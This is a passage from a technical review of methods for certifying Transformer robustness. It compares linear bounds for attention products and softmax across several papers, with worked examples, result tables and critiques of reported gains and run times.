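and the corresponding averages of $U_1$ and $U_2$, which have their own parameter. (In the paper the parameters run from −1 to 1.) An average of two lower bounds is again a lower bound, so every setting is sound. The mean gap is also the same for every setting, because the average of two planes that touch the surface at the same two corners touches it there too. The optimiser can therefore adjust the slopes without giving up anything by the older criterion.

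The other family starts from a curved lower bound,

$$Q = qk + \frac{r_k}{2 r_q}(q - m_q)^2 + \frac{r_q}{2 r_k}(k - m_k)^2 - r_q r_k.$$

This function is convex and never exceeds $qk$ in the rectangle. Its mean gap from $qk$ is $\tfrac{2}{3} r_q r_k$, which Huang and colleagues prove is the smallest possible for a convex quadratic lower bound. In the example, $Q$ is $2k - 1 + \tfrac12 (q + k - 2)^2$, a trough that curves upwards towards $(1, -1)$ and $(3, 1)$. Backsubstitution cannot propagate a quadratic function, so the method uses a plane tangent to $Q$. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes, so each of them is a sound lower bound on $qk$, and the optimiser tunes the point of contact. Planes tangent to a concave quadratic upper bound give linear upper bounds in the same way.

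The smaller mean gap belongs to the curved function, however, and the tangent planes don't inherit it. The tangent at the centre of the rectangle has a mean gap of $r_q r_k$, just like the McCormick planes, and is in fact the average of $L_1$ and $L_2$. The other tangent planes are looser. To see this, let

$$t = \frac{q - m_q}{r_q} + \frac{k - m_k}{r_k}, \qquad P = m_k q + m_q k - m_q m_k.$$

An interpolated plane has the form $P + r_q r_k (ct - 1)$ with $c$ between −1 and 1. A tangent plane has the form $P + r_q r_k (ct - 1 - c^2/2)$ with $c$ between −2 and 2. For the same slope, the tangent plane is lower by $r_q r_k c^2/2$. In the example, the tangent plane parallel to $L_1 = -q + k + 1$ is $-q + k + \tfrac12$. Tangent planes with $c$ outside $[-1, 1]$ are not parallel to any interpolated plane, but each lies on or below $L_1$ or $L_2$ throughout the rectangle. There is therefore little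 reason to prefer the tangent family unless it is easier to optimise.

The verifier adjusts the planes by ordinary gradient descent, which is possible because the final lower bound on the margin is a differentiable function of all the parameters. A sigmoid keeps each parameter within its permitted range. Tangent planes start at the centre of the rectangle, and interpolated planes start close to $L_1$ and $U_1$. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks also found its planes by gradient descent, but in 2020 Shi and colleagues considered that too slow for attention and looked for a closed formula instead.

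Huang and colleagues tested both families in the setting of Shi and colleagues, with text Transformers of one to three layers and four heads. The models classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews and of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews. From 20 correctly classified examples per dataset they formed 60 instances for Yelp and 50 for SST, each with one perturbed word. For every instance they searched for the largest certifiable radius in three norms. These are the average radii in the L-infinity norm:

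| Data | Layers | Planes of Shi and colleagues | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0269 | 0.0275 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.0164 | 0.0164 | 0.0173 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0103 | 0.0107 | 0.0112 |
| SST | 1 | 0.0346 | 0.0320 | 0.0348 |
| SST | 2 | 0.0244 | 0.0246 | 0.0249 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0204 | 0.0205 | 0.0210 |

The interpolated planes have the best average in every row, as expected from the algebra. They increase the average radius by 0.3% to 10% across all three norms. On the one-layer SST model, the tangent planes do worse than the fixed planes from 2020, which are not in the tangent family. The baseline radii for Yelp differ by a factor of up to 1.7 from those that Shi and colleagues reported, probably because the trained models and the sentences are different. Only comparisons within the table are therefore meaningful.

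The paper's introduction claims much more, namely that the approach can verify "85% of the instances that cannot be verified by existing methods". The experiments show instead that in more than 85% of cases, one of the new methods certified a larger radius than the baseline, by any amount. An increase of 1% counts as a win, but it would make a failed certificate succeed only if the required radius lay within that 1%. There were 990 cases, counting each combination of instance, depth and norm, and the wins listed for the two new methods add up to 849. (One row lists 54 wins among 50 instances, so at least one entry must be wrong.) On the one-layer SST model, the new methods won fewer than half of the cases.

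The interpolated family contains the 2020 planes, so with perfect optimisation it could never do worse. In practice it sometimes does, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the search problem being non-convex. The new methods are also slower, taking up to 100 seconds for a three-layer network at one fixed radius, compared with 21 for the baseline. Finding the largest radius takes about 15 such runs, so one instance can take 25 minutes instead of five.

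In a separate test on three-layer networks, Huang and colleagues optimised the widths of the intermediate intervals instead of the margin. The intervals became narrower than the baseline's, and the advantage grew with depth. The test used an L2 radius of 0.3, which is larger than the average radius any of the methods could certify for these networks.

### Writing the choice with a ReLU

Liu and colleagues approach the problem from the network side and call their method BuFFeT. At any point in the rectangle, the larger of $L_1$ and $L_2$ is the better lower bound. Its mean gap is only $\tfrac13 r_q r_k$, a third of the gap of either plane, and no convex lower bound can do better. It isn't linear, though, because the better plane changes along a diagonal. Keeping both planes for every product would also multiply the number of cases at each step. Liu and colleagues therefore write the maximum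 as

$$\max(L_1, L_2) = L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1).$$

If $L_2$ is larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. The smaller of the two upper planes is likewise $U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2)$. Both formulas need only the lower line for ReLU, with its adjustable slope, here called $\alpha$. Putting this line in place of the ReLU gives

$$L_1 + \alpha (L_2 - L_1) = (1 - \alpha) L_1 + \alpha L_2,$$

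which is the interpolated family again. What the ReLU form contributes is a link to existing methods for choosing the slope. Liu and colleagues try two of them.

r-BuFFeT uses the area rule of Singh and colleagues, which picks slope 1 or 0 according to whether the input of the ReLU reaches further above or below zero. Here the rule runs into a difficulty that the paper doesn't discuss. With the intervals for $q$ and $k$, the difference $L_2 - L_1$ always ranges over $[-4 r_q r_k,\ 4 r_q r_k]$. In the example it is $2q + 2k - 4$, which runs from −4 to 4. The two sides are always equal, so the rule as stated never makes a choice. The published results of r-BuFFeT do differ from the baseline, so the code must break the tie in some way or compute the range differently. For ordinary ReLUs, the paper's appendix gives slope 1 in a tie. If the code does the same for products, r-BuFFeT simply uses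 $L_2$ and $U_2$ everywhere.

o-BuFFeT treats every $\alpha$ as a variable and tunes them all with Adam, an optimiser common in neural network training. It minimises $\log(1 + e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the current lower bound on the smallest margin, and stops as soon as $M$ is positive. In one Yelp example it began from random slopes with a bound far worse than the baseline's. It reached a positive margin after about 100 steps and overtook the baseline after about 600. In another, where the baseline failed, it found a certificate after about 800 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's slopes in future, which is close to what Huang and colleagues do.

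The evaluation covered ten text models. Eight are Transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp, each with eight heads and a hidden size of 512. The other two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer variant of BERT. Each model had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400, and each task was a search for the largest L1 radius around a single word.

With one layer, both versions of BuFFeT performed about as well as the baseline on SST and slightly better on Yelp. The advantage grew with depth. On the six-layer models, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's with r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times with o-BuFFeT, and on TinyBERT the best ratio was about 2.7. These ratios come from the most favourable tasks, so they are consistent with the much smaller average gains that Huang and colleagues found at up to three layers. r-BuFFeT did worse than the baseline in a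 few tasks on the six-layer Yelp model and both TinyBERT models, while o-BuFFeT did worse in one of the 1,400 tasks.

The average times in seconds for the SST models show what the tuning costs:

| Model | Baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

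Across both datasets, o-BuFFeT took between 33 and 97 times as long as the baseline. The ratio doesn't grow with depth, because each optimisation step takes about as long as one run of the baseline and the number of steps stays roughly constant. On the six-layer SST model, o-BuFFeT took 16 minutes per task, compared with 11 seconds for the baseline.

### What the comparisons leave untested

Both 2026 papers use the method of Shi and colleagues as their main baseline, but neither compares its planes with the other's or with the 2024 interpolation. Huang and colleagues don't cite the 2024 paper, and Liu and colleagues mention it only as an example of branch and bound, a technique that splits a problem into cases. All three methods tune the same planes, so any difference between them would have to come from the optimiser, its starting point and the number of steps.

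Liu and colleagues also don't compare against *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), which bounds the products with zonotopes, sets whose coordinates share common sources of variation. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues report average radii 28 times larger than those of the best method at the time. Huang and colleagues, however, write that the zonotope approach is faster than the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues but not more precise. The two statements may refer to different versions of the 2020 method, because Shi and colleagues tested both full backsubstitution and a mixture of forward and backward steps that needs less computation. Liu and colleagues use the mixture as their baseline, so a comparison with zonotopes on their six-layer models would have been informative.

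For a Vision Transformer, the larger open question is how much better planes help when every token changes at once, which neither paper measured. If an attacker may alter only one word, then in the first layer both factors change in only one score per head, the score of that word with itself. Every other score has at least one constant factor, so the planes are exact whichever ones the verifier uses. In a sentence of 32 words, that leaves one score out of 1,024 to relax. With an L-infinity box around an image, 38,416 of the 38,809 scores need relaxing in each head of the first layer of ViT-Base, all except those that involve the class token. Huang and colleagues note that a change to one word affects every position from the second layer onwards, and they take this as evidence that their method can handle the general case. This shows that the method runs when every position changes, but the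 perturbation still originates in a single token.

The number of parameters could also be an obstacle. Giving every product in ViT-Base's 5.6 million scores one parameter for its lower plane and one for its upper plane would require about 715 million parameters for the scores alone, more than eight times the number of weights in the network. The products of attention weights and values, which use the same planes, would add more. Sharing parameters between products would reduce the number but loosen the bounds somewhat.

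Besides the 2020 baseline, Liu and colleagues make one small comparison with the softmax bounds that Wei and colleagues published in 2023. On the three-layer SST model, at a fixed radius, o-BuFFeT raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average. The softmax bounds raised it by 1.18%, more than twice as much, and the two methods together raised it by 1.61%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains because o-BuFFeT improves the planes for the products, while the other method tightens the bounds for softmax.

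## Bounding softmax one operation at a time

Softmax converts the scores of one query token into attention weights. In the test by Liu and colleagues, tighter softmax bounds raised the margin more than better product planes did, so this step deserves some care. To keep the formulas short, fix one query token and drop its index. Its scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, each with its own interval $l_j \le s_j \le h_j$, and the weight on the first token is

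$$a_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

By symmetry, whatever holds for $a_1$ holds for the other weights.

### Exponential, sum, reciprocal, product

Shi and colleagues split this formula into four operations and bound them in order. The exponential is convex, so a chord between its end points lies above it and any tangent lies below it. For a score $s$ in $[l, h]$ and a tangent that touches at $c$,

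$$e^c (s - c + 1) \;\le\; e^s \;\le\; e^l + \frac{e^h - e^l}{h - l}(s - l).$$

Every choice of $c$ is sound, and Shi and colleagues prefer the midpoint of the interval. But a tangent falls below zero if one follows it far enough to the left, and the exponentials are about to go into a denominator. If the lower bound on their sum reached zero, the reciprocal would have no finite upper bound. The tangent is positive at $s = l$ only if $c < l + 1$, so the rule is

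$$c = \min\left(\frac{l + h}{2},\; l + 0.99\right).$$

Adding up the lines for all the exponentials bounds the sum $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$ and gives an interval $[l_Z, h_Z]$ for it, with $l_Z > 0$. The reciprocal is convex for positive $Z$, so the same recipe works again:

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(2 - \frac{Z}{c}\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{Z} \;\le\; \frac{1}{l_Z} + \frac{1}{h_Z} - \frac{Z}{l_Z h_Z}.$$

Here $c$ is the point where the lower line touches the curve $1/Z$. That line is positive when $Z < 2c$, and setting $c$ to the midpoint of $[l_Z, h_Z]$ guarantees this over the whole interval. The coefficient of $Z$ is negative in both linear bounds, so by the sign rule the upper bound on $1/Z$ uses the lower bound on the sum, and vice versa.

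The last operation multiplies $e^{s_1}$ by $1/Z$, which the product planes can handle. Shi and colleagues considered bounding the quotient $x/y$ directly but found it harder. Their proof for products relies on the gap being smallest at a corner of the rectangle. For a quotient it can be smallest partway along an edge, because $x/y$ is a convex curve in $y$ when $x$ is fixed and positive. (The numerical example in their appendix doesn't show this. The plane there touches the quotient at $(0.1, 0.1)$ but lies 0.5 above it at the corner $(0.05, 0.05)$, so the gap is smaller at that corner.)

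### Dividing by the numerator

The weakness of this chain is that $e^{s_1}$ appears twice, once on top and once inside the sum. Take two scores, each in $[0, 1]$. Each exponential lies in $[1, e]$ and their sum in $[2, 2e]$, so dividing the intervals puts the weight in

$$\left[\frac{1}{2e},\; \frac{e}{2}\right] = [0.184,\; 1.359].$$

To reach 1.359, $s_1$ would have to be 1 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator.

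The remedy is to divide the numerator and the denominator by $e^{s_1}$:

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{s_j - s_1}}.$$

Now the only varying quantities are the differences $d_j = s_j - s_1$. In the example $d_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so the weight lies in $[0.269, 0.731]$. This is exact, because the scores $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ attain the two ends. With any number of tokens, a weight rises with its own score and falls with all the others, so its exact range over the score box is

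$$\underline{a} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{h_j - l_1}}, \qquad \overline{a} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{l_j - h_1}}.$$

The difference form helps most for tokens that receive a lot of attention. With 197 tokens whose scores all lie in $[0, 1]$, dividing intervals gives an upper bound of 0.01380 on the first token's weight, and the exact maximum is 0.01368. The term $e^{s_1}$ appears twice in the softmax formula, but this hardly matters when it makes up about half a percent of the sum. If the first score instead lies in $[5, 6]$ and the other 196 stay in $[0, 1]$, dividing intervals gives $[0.158, 1.171]$, while the true range is $[0.218, 0.673]$.

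It can also beat the score box. Suppose the same pixel $x$ in $[0, 1]$ sets both scores, with $s_1 = s_2 = x$. Backsubstitution applied to the difference as a single expression gives $d_2 = 0$, and the weight is exactly 0.5. This is the trick that verifiers use for the margin. In attention, something similar happens all the time, because all scores of one query token share the same query:

$$s_j - s_1 = \frac{q \cdot (k_j - k_1)}{\sqrt{D_h}}.$$

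If two keys move together, their difference barely changes even when both scores do.

The difference form requires more relaxations than the chain of Shi and colleagues. For one query token, the chain uses $n$ exponentials, one reciprocal and $n$ products. The difference form uses no products, but it has a separate sum for every weight, which takes $n(n-1)$ exponentials and $n$ reciprocals in total. For one head of ViT-Base, the difference form uses 7.6 million exponentials and the chain uses 38,809.

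The formula is elementary algebra, and *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, the 2021 paper on the zonotope verifier DeepT, seems to have introduced it to Transformer certification. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) credit DeepT with the difference form and note that it avoids a multiplication that Shi and colleagues need. The developers of boundlab, a verification library, call the formula the "DeepT decomposition" and use it for linear bounds as well as zonotopes.

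### Curved bounds from two decompositions

Wei and colleagues start from the difference form and postpone linear bounds for as long as possible. They look for a convex function below the weight and a concave function above it. The region between these functions is convex, so standard optimisation software can handle it, and tangent planes to the functions give linear bounds, as they did for products.

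From here on, let $Z$ stand for the sum of the exponentiated differences, $Z = 1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{d_j}$, so that $a_1 = 1/Z$. Its smallest and largest values are $1/\overline{a}$ and $1/\underline{a}$. Let $\hat{Z}$ be the linear function that results from replacing each exponential in $Z$ by its chord. The exponential-reciprocal bounds, ER for short, are

$$L^{\mathrm{ER}} = \frac{1}{\hat{Z}}, \qquad U^{\mathrm{ER}} = \overline{a} + \underline{a} - \overline{a}\,\underline{a}\,Z.$$

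The lower bound keeps the curve of the reciprocal, and the upper bound keeps the curve of the exponentials.

The other decomposition goes through a logarithm. Since $a_1 = e^{-\log Z}$, one can bound the outer exponential by a chord and keep $\log Z$, the log-sum-exp function, which is convex in the scores. The resulting upper bound is

$$U^{\mathrm{LSE}} = \frac{\overline{a}\,\big(\log(1/\underline{a}) - \log Z\big) + \underline{a}\,\big(\log Z - \log(1/\overline{a})\big)}{\log(1/\underline{a}) - \log(1/\overline{a})}.$$

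The lower bound is harder to build because it needs a concave function above $\log Z$. With two scores, $\log Z$ depends on a single difference, so a chord is enough, and the result is a weighted geometric mean of $\underline{a}$ and $\overline{a}$. For more scores, Wei and colleagues offer two versions. LSE divides $e^{s_1}$ by the sum of the chords for $e^{s_1}, \dots, e^{s_n}$. LSE\* first subtracts the score with the highest midpoint from every score, then draws the chords. The shifted scores are mostly negative, where the exponential is flat and a chord stays close to the curve, but their intervals are wider. If $s_1$ has the highest midpoint, LSE\* is the same as the ER lower bound.

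Wei and colleagues prove that, for any number of scores, both ER bounds are at least as tight as the older linear ones, and the LSE upper bound is at least as tight as the ER upper bound. Both upper bounds are weighted averages of $\underline{a}$ and $\overline{a}$, and because the logarithm is concave, the LSE bound never puts more weight on $\overline{a}$ than the ER bound does. For the lower bounds, they prove that LSE is at least as tight as ER only for two scores. In that case, the ER bound is a weighted harmonic mean of $\underline{a}$ and $\overline{a}$ with the same weights as the geometric mean, so it never exceeds the geometric mean.

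With three or more scores, the evidence for the LSE lower bounds is numerical. Wei and colleagues drew random weight vectors, put intervals around the corresponding scores and averaged the gaps over 1,000 points in each of 100 boxes. The plain LSE bound had the smaller average gap when no weight dominated, up to a largest mean weight of about 0.8, and LSE\* had the smaller gap from about 0.9. For the small weights, the better of the two had a gap at least 2.5 times smaller than that of the ER bound. For a dominant weight, LSE\* coincided with ER, and in a minority of boxes the ER bound was tighter than the competing LSE bound. For the upper bounds, the LSE gap was about half the ER gap throughout.

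### Tangent planes

For backsubstitution, Wei and colleagues replace each bound with its tangent plane at the midpoint of the score intervals. The table compares the methods on the example with two scores in $[0, 1]$. The middle column lists the bounds at the centre of the box, where the true weight is 0.5, and the last column lists the extremes of the planes over the whole box.

| Linear bounds | At the centre | Over the whole box |
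|---|---|---|
| Chain of Shi and colleagues | 0.329 to 0.976 | 0.221 to 1.497 |
| Same chain in difference form | 0.353 to 0.731 | 0.037 to 1.000 |
| Tangents to the ER bounds | 0.393 to 0.607 | 0.212 to 0.803 |
| Tangents to the two-score LSE bounds | 0.443 to 0.556 | 0.222 to 0.787 |
| True weight | 0.5 | 0.269 to 0.731 |

None of the planes matches the exact interval at the extremes, so a verifier should also compute $\underline{a}$ and $\overline{a}$ and use them wherever it needs an interval for the weight. The planes are still useful because they record how the weight depends on the scores.

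The second row is the baseline, called "lin", in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. It combines the lines of Shi and colleagues with the difference form, so it already improves on the 2020 chain, and the results of Wei and colleagues measure only the gains beyond the difference form. The baseline also touches the reciprocal at a different point, which is why its lower extreme of 0.037 is so poor.

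The proofs about curved bounds don't fully carry over to the planes, because a tangent plane can be looser than the older plane at some points of the box. But the midpoint tangent's mean gap can't be larger than the older plane's. As with product planes, the mean gap depends only on the plane's value at the centre, and the midpoint tangent meets the curved bound there. The smallest mean gap may not give the best certificate, though, for either softmax or products.

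Wei and colleagues believe that their planes give tighter bounds because the older method applies linear bounds at every step and so accumulates error, whereas theirs applies them once, at the end. The algebra points to a narrower cause for the ER planes, which, unlike the LSE planes, don't need the new decomposition. The older lower plane is already tangent to $L^{\mathrm{ER}}$, at a different point. The older upper plane becomes tangent to $U^{\mathrm{ER}}$ if the verifier uses the exact minimum of $Z$ for the reciprocal's chord, instead of the smaller value that the tangents to the exponentials give. In the example, this change alone turns the second row's upper bound into the third row's.

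A convex solver can also use the curved bounds directly, without tangents. Wei and colleagues did this for groups of five small MNIST networks without attention, bounding the worst average penalty for low confidence in the correct digit. At a radius of 4/256, the bound fell from 0.726 with the older lines to 0.690 with LSE\*, while an attack reached a penalty of 0.407. The time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds with a general-purpose solver.

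### Tests on attention networks

For networks with attention, Wei and colleagues used the tangent planes inside a CROWN/DeepPoly verifier. They trained three MNIST classifiers to resist attacks and tried to certify the first 500 test images in an L-infinity box, with pixel values in $[0, 1]$. These are the certified rates in per cent, counting all 500 images, including those that the network misclassifies:

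| Network (accuracy) | Radius | Older lines | ER | LSE | LSE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2) | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 5/256 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium (98.2) | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Big (99.0) | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
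| Big | 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Big | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

LSE\* has the highest certification rate in every row, and on the medium network at 5/256 its rate is more than double that of the older linear bounds. Wei and colleagues suggest running several bounds, since plain LSE certified nine cases that LSE\* missed. Their totals need correcting, because they report 2,572 certificates out of 4,500 for LSE\* and 2,628 for all four methods together, but the percentages in the table work out to 2,837 for LSE\* alone.

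These networks differ greatly from a Vision Transformer. A fully connected layer combines all 784 pixels into 16, 144 or 256 numbers, which the network splits into two tokens (small) or four (medium and big). Each softmax therefore has two or four scores, compared with 197 in ViT-Base. The networks also have no patches and only one attention layer.

The text model classifies film reviews from SST-2, the two-class version of SST, with an accuracy of about 74%. It has the same attention block as the small MNIST network, so its softmax also has two scores. The perturbation applies to the vectors of the whole sentence. At radii of 0.02 and 0.04 all four methods certified the same share, 68.8% and 63.2%. Beyond that they separated slightly. Each column here is one radius:

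| Bounds | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older lines | 56.6 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 39.0 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| ER | 56.8 | 52.0 | 46.2 | 39.8 | 33.0 | 26.8 |
| LSE | 57.6 | 52.4 | 47.2 | 40.6 | 34.0 | 28.2 |
| LSE\* | 57.4 | 52.4 | 46.8 | 40.6 | 33.6 | 27.2 |

The largest gain is 2.2 percentage points, and here plain LSE always does at least as well as LSE\*. The small MNIST network gained 10 to 15 points with an identical attention block, so the benefit depends heavily on the trained weights and the data. A likely reason is that the score intervals were narrower in the text model, but Wei and colleagues don't report the interval widths.

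### Where the formulas break down

In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^x$ overflows once $x$ exceeds about 88.7. As *The Two-Pass Softmax Algorithm* explains, ordinary softmax code usually avoids this by first subtracting the largest score from every score. A verifier can also shift the scores, since subtracting the same number from all of them leaves the weights unchanged. It should subtract a constant, such as the largest upper end $h_j$, because the largest score itself varies with the image and would need its own relaxation. In the chain of Shi and colleagues, the exponentials of very negative scores can then round to zero, and the sum may lose its positive lower bound. The difference form avoids this because its sum always includes the 1. But a shift doesn't change the differences, so if one of them can exceed 88.7, the verifier has to use constant bounds for that weight.

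The code also has to treat a score as a constant when its interval has width zero, because the slope of the chord is then $0/0$. This happens in every Vision Transformer, since the class token's score with itself is constant in the first layer.

Wide score intervals loosen the bounds more. Once an interval is wider than 1.98, the rule of Shi and colleagues places the tangent point at $l + 0.99$, and the tangent's value at the lower end is 37 times smaller than the exponential. With two scores in $[0, 2]$, the tangents give a lower bound of 0.054 on the sum, although the sum is never below 2. The upper bound on the reciprocal then becomes 18.6 instead of 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives the correct lower bound with almost no extra computation, so the verifier should use that instead.

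The older lines in difference form have the same weakness. When a difference has an interval wider than about 1.75, its tangent drops to zero at the lower end. If that happens to every difference, the upper bound on the weight rises to 1 at that corner of the box, which is uninformative. Differences have wider intervals than scores, so score intervals of width 0.9 are enough to cause this. In the random tests of Wei and colleagues, with 16 scores and score intervals of width 2, the older upper bound on a small weight had a mean gap at least ten times that of the constant $\overline{a}$. With 128 scores, the factor was over 100. With score intervals of width 0.4, the older bound was better than the constant.

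Tangent planes can still give bounds outside $[0, 1]$, the range of a softmax weight. For two scores whose difference lies in $[-6, 6]$, the plane tangent to the LSE upper bound reaches 1.38 at one end, and the plane tangent to the lower bound falls to −0.10 at the other. These bounds are sound, but looser than they need to be. The verifier can clip the weight's interval to $[\underline{a}, \overline{a}]$ before multiplying the weight by a value vector. It can't clip the plane, because the result would no longer be linear, but it can replace the plane with the constant bound or use a weighted average of the two. Each bound still applies to a single weight, so the bounds don't force the weights to sum to 1.

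## Bounding all attention weights together

Suppose for now that the value vectors are fixed. The contribution of one query token to the margin is then a weighted sum of its attention weights,

$$F = \sum_j c_j a_j,$$

where the coefficient $c_j$ combines the value vector of token $j$ with whatever the later layers do to it. Bounds on single weights allow combinations that don't sum to 1, and the worst of these combinations decides the bound on $F$.

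With three scores in $[0, 1]$, each attention weight lies in $[0.155, 0.576]$. For $F = 0 \cdot a_1 + 1 \cdot a_2 + 2 \cdot a_3$, setting $a_2$ and $a_3$ to their lower bounds gives $F \ge 3 \cdot 0.155 \approx 0.466$. But the weights sum to 1, so if both were that small, $a_1$ would have to be 0.689, which is above its maximum.

Minimising $F$ over all weights that stay within their intervals and sum to 1 gives a better bound. This is a linear program, and a simple greedy method solves it. The method sets every weight to its lower end, then adds the remaining share to the weight with the smallest coefficient until that weight reaches its upper end, then to the weight with the next smallest, and so on. In the example, 0.534 remains, of which 0.421 goes to $a_1$ and 0.113 to $a_2$. The weights are then $(0.576, 0.269, 0.155)$, and the bound rises to 0.579. Ataei proves that a greedy procedure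 still works with an added limit on how far the weights may move in total, and reports that it handles a million tokens in 1.4 seconds.

The bound is still loose with the sum constraint, because no scores in the box produce those three weights. The weight $a_1$ reaches 0.576 only when $s_2$ and $s_3$ are both 0, which makes $a_2$ and $a_3$ both 0.212. That gives $F = 0.636$, the true minimum over the score box.

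### Replacing one weight by one minus the others

A verifier that uses backsubstitution needs linear bounds, so it can't simply run the greedy procedure and carry on. As Wei and colleagues point out, the zonotope verifier DeepT enforces the sum constraint, while the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues don't. Shao and colleagues bring the constraint into linear bounds by rewriting one weight. They pick an index $k$ and replace $a_k$ with $1 - \sum_{i \ne k} a_i$, which turns the weighted sum into

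$$F = c_k + \sum_{i \ne k} (c_i - c_k)\, a_i.$$

The rewriting is exact. The verifier then bounds the remaining weights as before but no longer uses the bounds on $a_k$, so the choice of $k$ matters.

Shao and colleagues choose the weight with the widest interval as $a_k$. After the substitution, the verifier can only bound $a_k$ between one minus the sum of the other upper ends and one minus the sum of the other lower ends. This implied interval is as wide as all the other intervals combined, so it is narrowest when $a_k$ has the widest interval of its own. They add that the substitution loses nothing if the implied interval lies inside the old one, but with the exact weight intervals of the previous section, this can't happen once three or more scores vary. In the example, the implied interval is $[-0.152, 0.689]$, twice as wide as the original.

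The table shows the lower bound on $F$ for each choice of $k$. One column uses constant intervals, and the other two use midpoint tangent planes to the ER and LSE bounds.

| Weight replaced | Intervals | ER planes | LSE planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.466 | 0.523 | 0.580 |
| $a_2$ | 0.579 | 0.532 | 0.579 |
| $a_3$ | 0.272 | 0.343 | 0.478 |

Replacing $a_1$ changes nothing, because its coefficient is 0. Replacing $a_2$ tightens the bound with intervals and ER planes and makes almost no difference with LSE planes. Replacing $a_3$ loosens the bound in every column. It changes the coefficients to −2, −1 and 0, so the interval bound sets both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to 0.576, although their sum can't exceed 1.

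All three intervals have the same width here, so the widest-interval rule doesn't determine which weight to replace. The rule can also lead to a bad choice after a small change to the example. If $s_3$ ranges over $[0, 1.1]$ instead of $[0, 1]$, then $a_3$ has the widest interval, and replacing it lowers the interval bound from 0.459 to 0.272. Replacing $a_2$ would have raised the bound to 0.579.

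The rule goes wrong because it ignores the coefficients. Since the weights sum to 1, one can subtract any constant $\lambda$ from all the coefficients and add it back outside the sum:

$$F = \lambda + \sum_i (c_i - \lambda)\, a_i.$$

Replacing $a_k$ corresponds to $\lambda = c_k$, and leaving the expression unchanged corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. With constant intervals, the lower bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of $\lambda$ with kinks only at the coefficients. Its maximum is therefore at one of the coefficients, and by linear programming duality it equals the greedy bound. A verifier can therefore get the full benefit of the sum constraint by trying the substitution for every $k$ and keeping the best bound. With linear bounds on the weights, the best $\lambda$ may fall between two coefficients. Every $\lambda$ gives a sound bound, so an optimiser could tune it along with the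 slopes.

### The evidence for the substitution

Shao and colleagues tested the refinement on small synthetic networks with two hidden ReLU layers, a softmax and a final linear layer that outputs one number. They varied the number of softmax inputs from 2 to 30. For each size they certified 1,000 models, with random inputs and random weights in the final layer, at a radius of 0.1. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the output was considerably smaller with the refinement, even for the larger sizes. The softmax in their Vision Transformer has 81 inputs, one for each patch and one for the class token, far more than the maximum of 30 they tested.

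A short calculation suggests when to expect this result. If each $a_i$ is bounded by a constant interval of width $w_i$, the distance between the bounds on $F$ is $\sum_i |c_i| w_i$ before the substitution and $\sum_i |c_i - c_k| w_i$ after it. The term for $a_k$ disappears, but the others usually grow. If the coefficients are independent normal draws with mean zero, $|c_i - c_k|$ is on average $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as $|c_i|$. The substitution then reduces the average distance only if $w_k$ is more than 29% of the total width. It can be as much as half when one token receives most of the attention, but it is far less than 29% when 81 tokens share the attention evenly. The synthetic networks may have had concentrated attention weights, or the substitution may help more with linear bounds than with constant intervals.

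The distance between two bounds can also stay the same when one of them gets looser. In the running example, replacing $a_3$ lowers the lower bound from 0.466 to 0.272 and the upper bound from 1.728 to 1.534, so the distance stays at 1.262. A certificate depends only on the lower bound on the margin, so we would miss this loss if we measured only the distance.

On their text recognition models, Shao and colleagues report that the refinement raised the certified rate on all six datasets, both for the Vision Transformer and for a recurrent model with attention. They write that they "never observe an instance" in which it harmed the certified rate. This is consistent with the example, because the rate over 200 images can rise while the bounds for some of them get worse, and an image loses its certificate only if its bound drops below zero. A verifier can avoid these worse bounds by computing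 the bound with and without the substitution and keeping the better one, which requires a second pass.

### Planes through the corners

The sum constraint limits which weights can occur together, but it does not specify how they depend on the scores. In *GaLileo* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues bound this dependence by treating each attention weight as one function of all $n$ scores and enclosing it between two planes, without splitting softmax into exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal.

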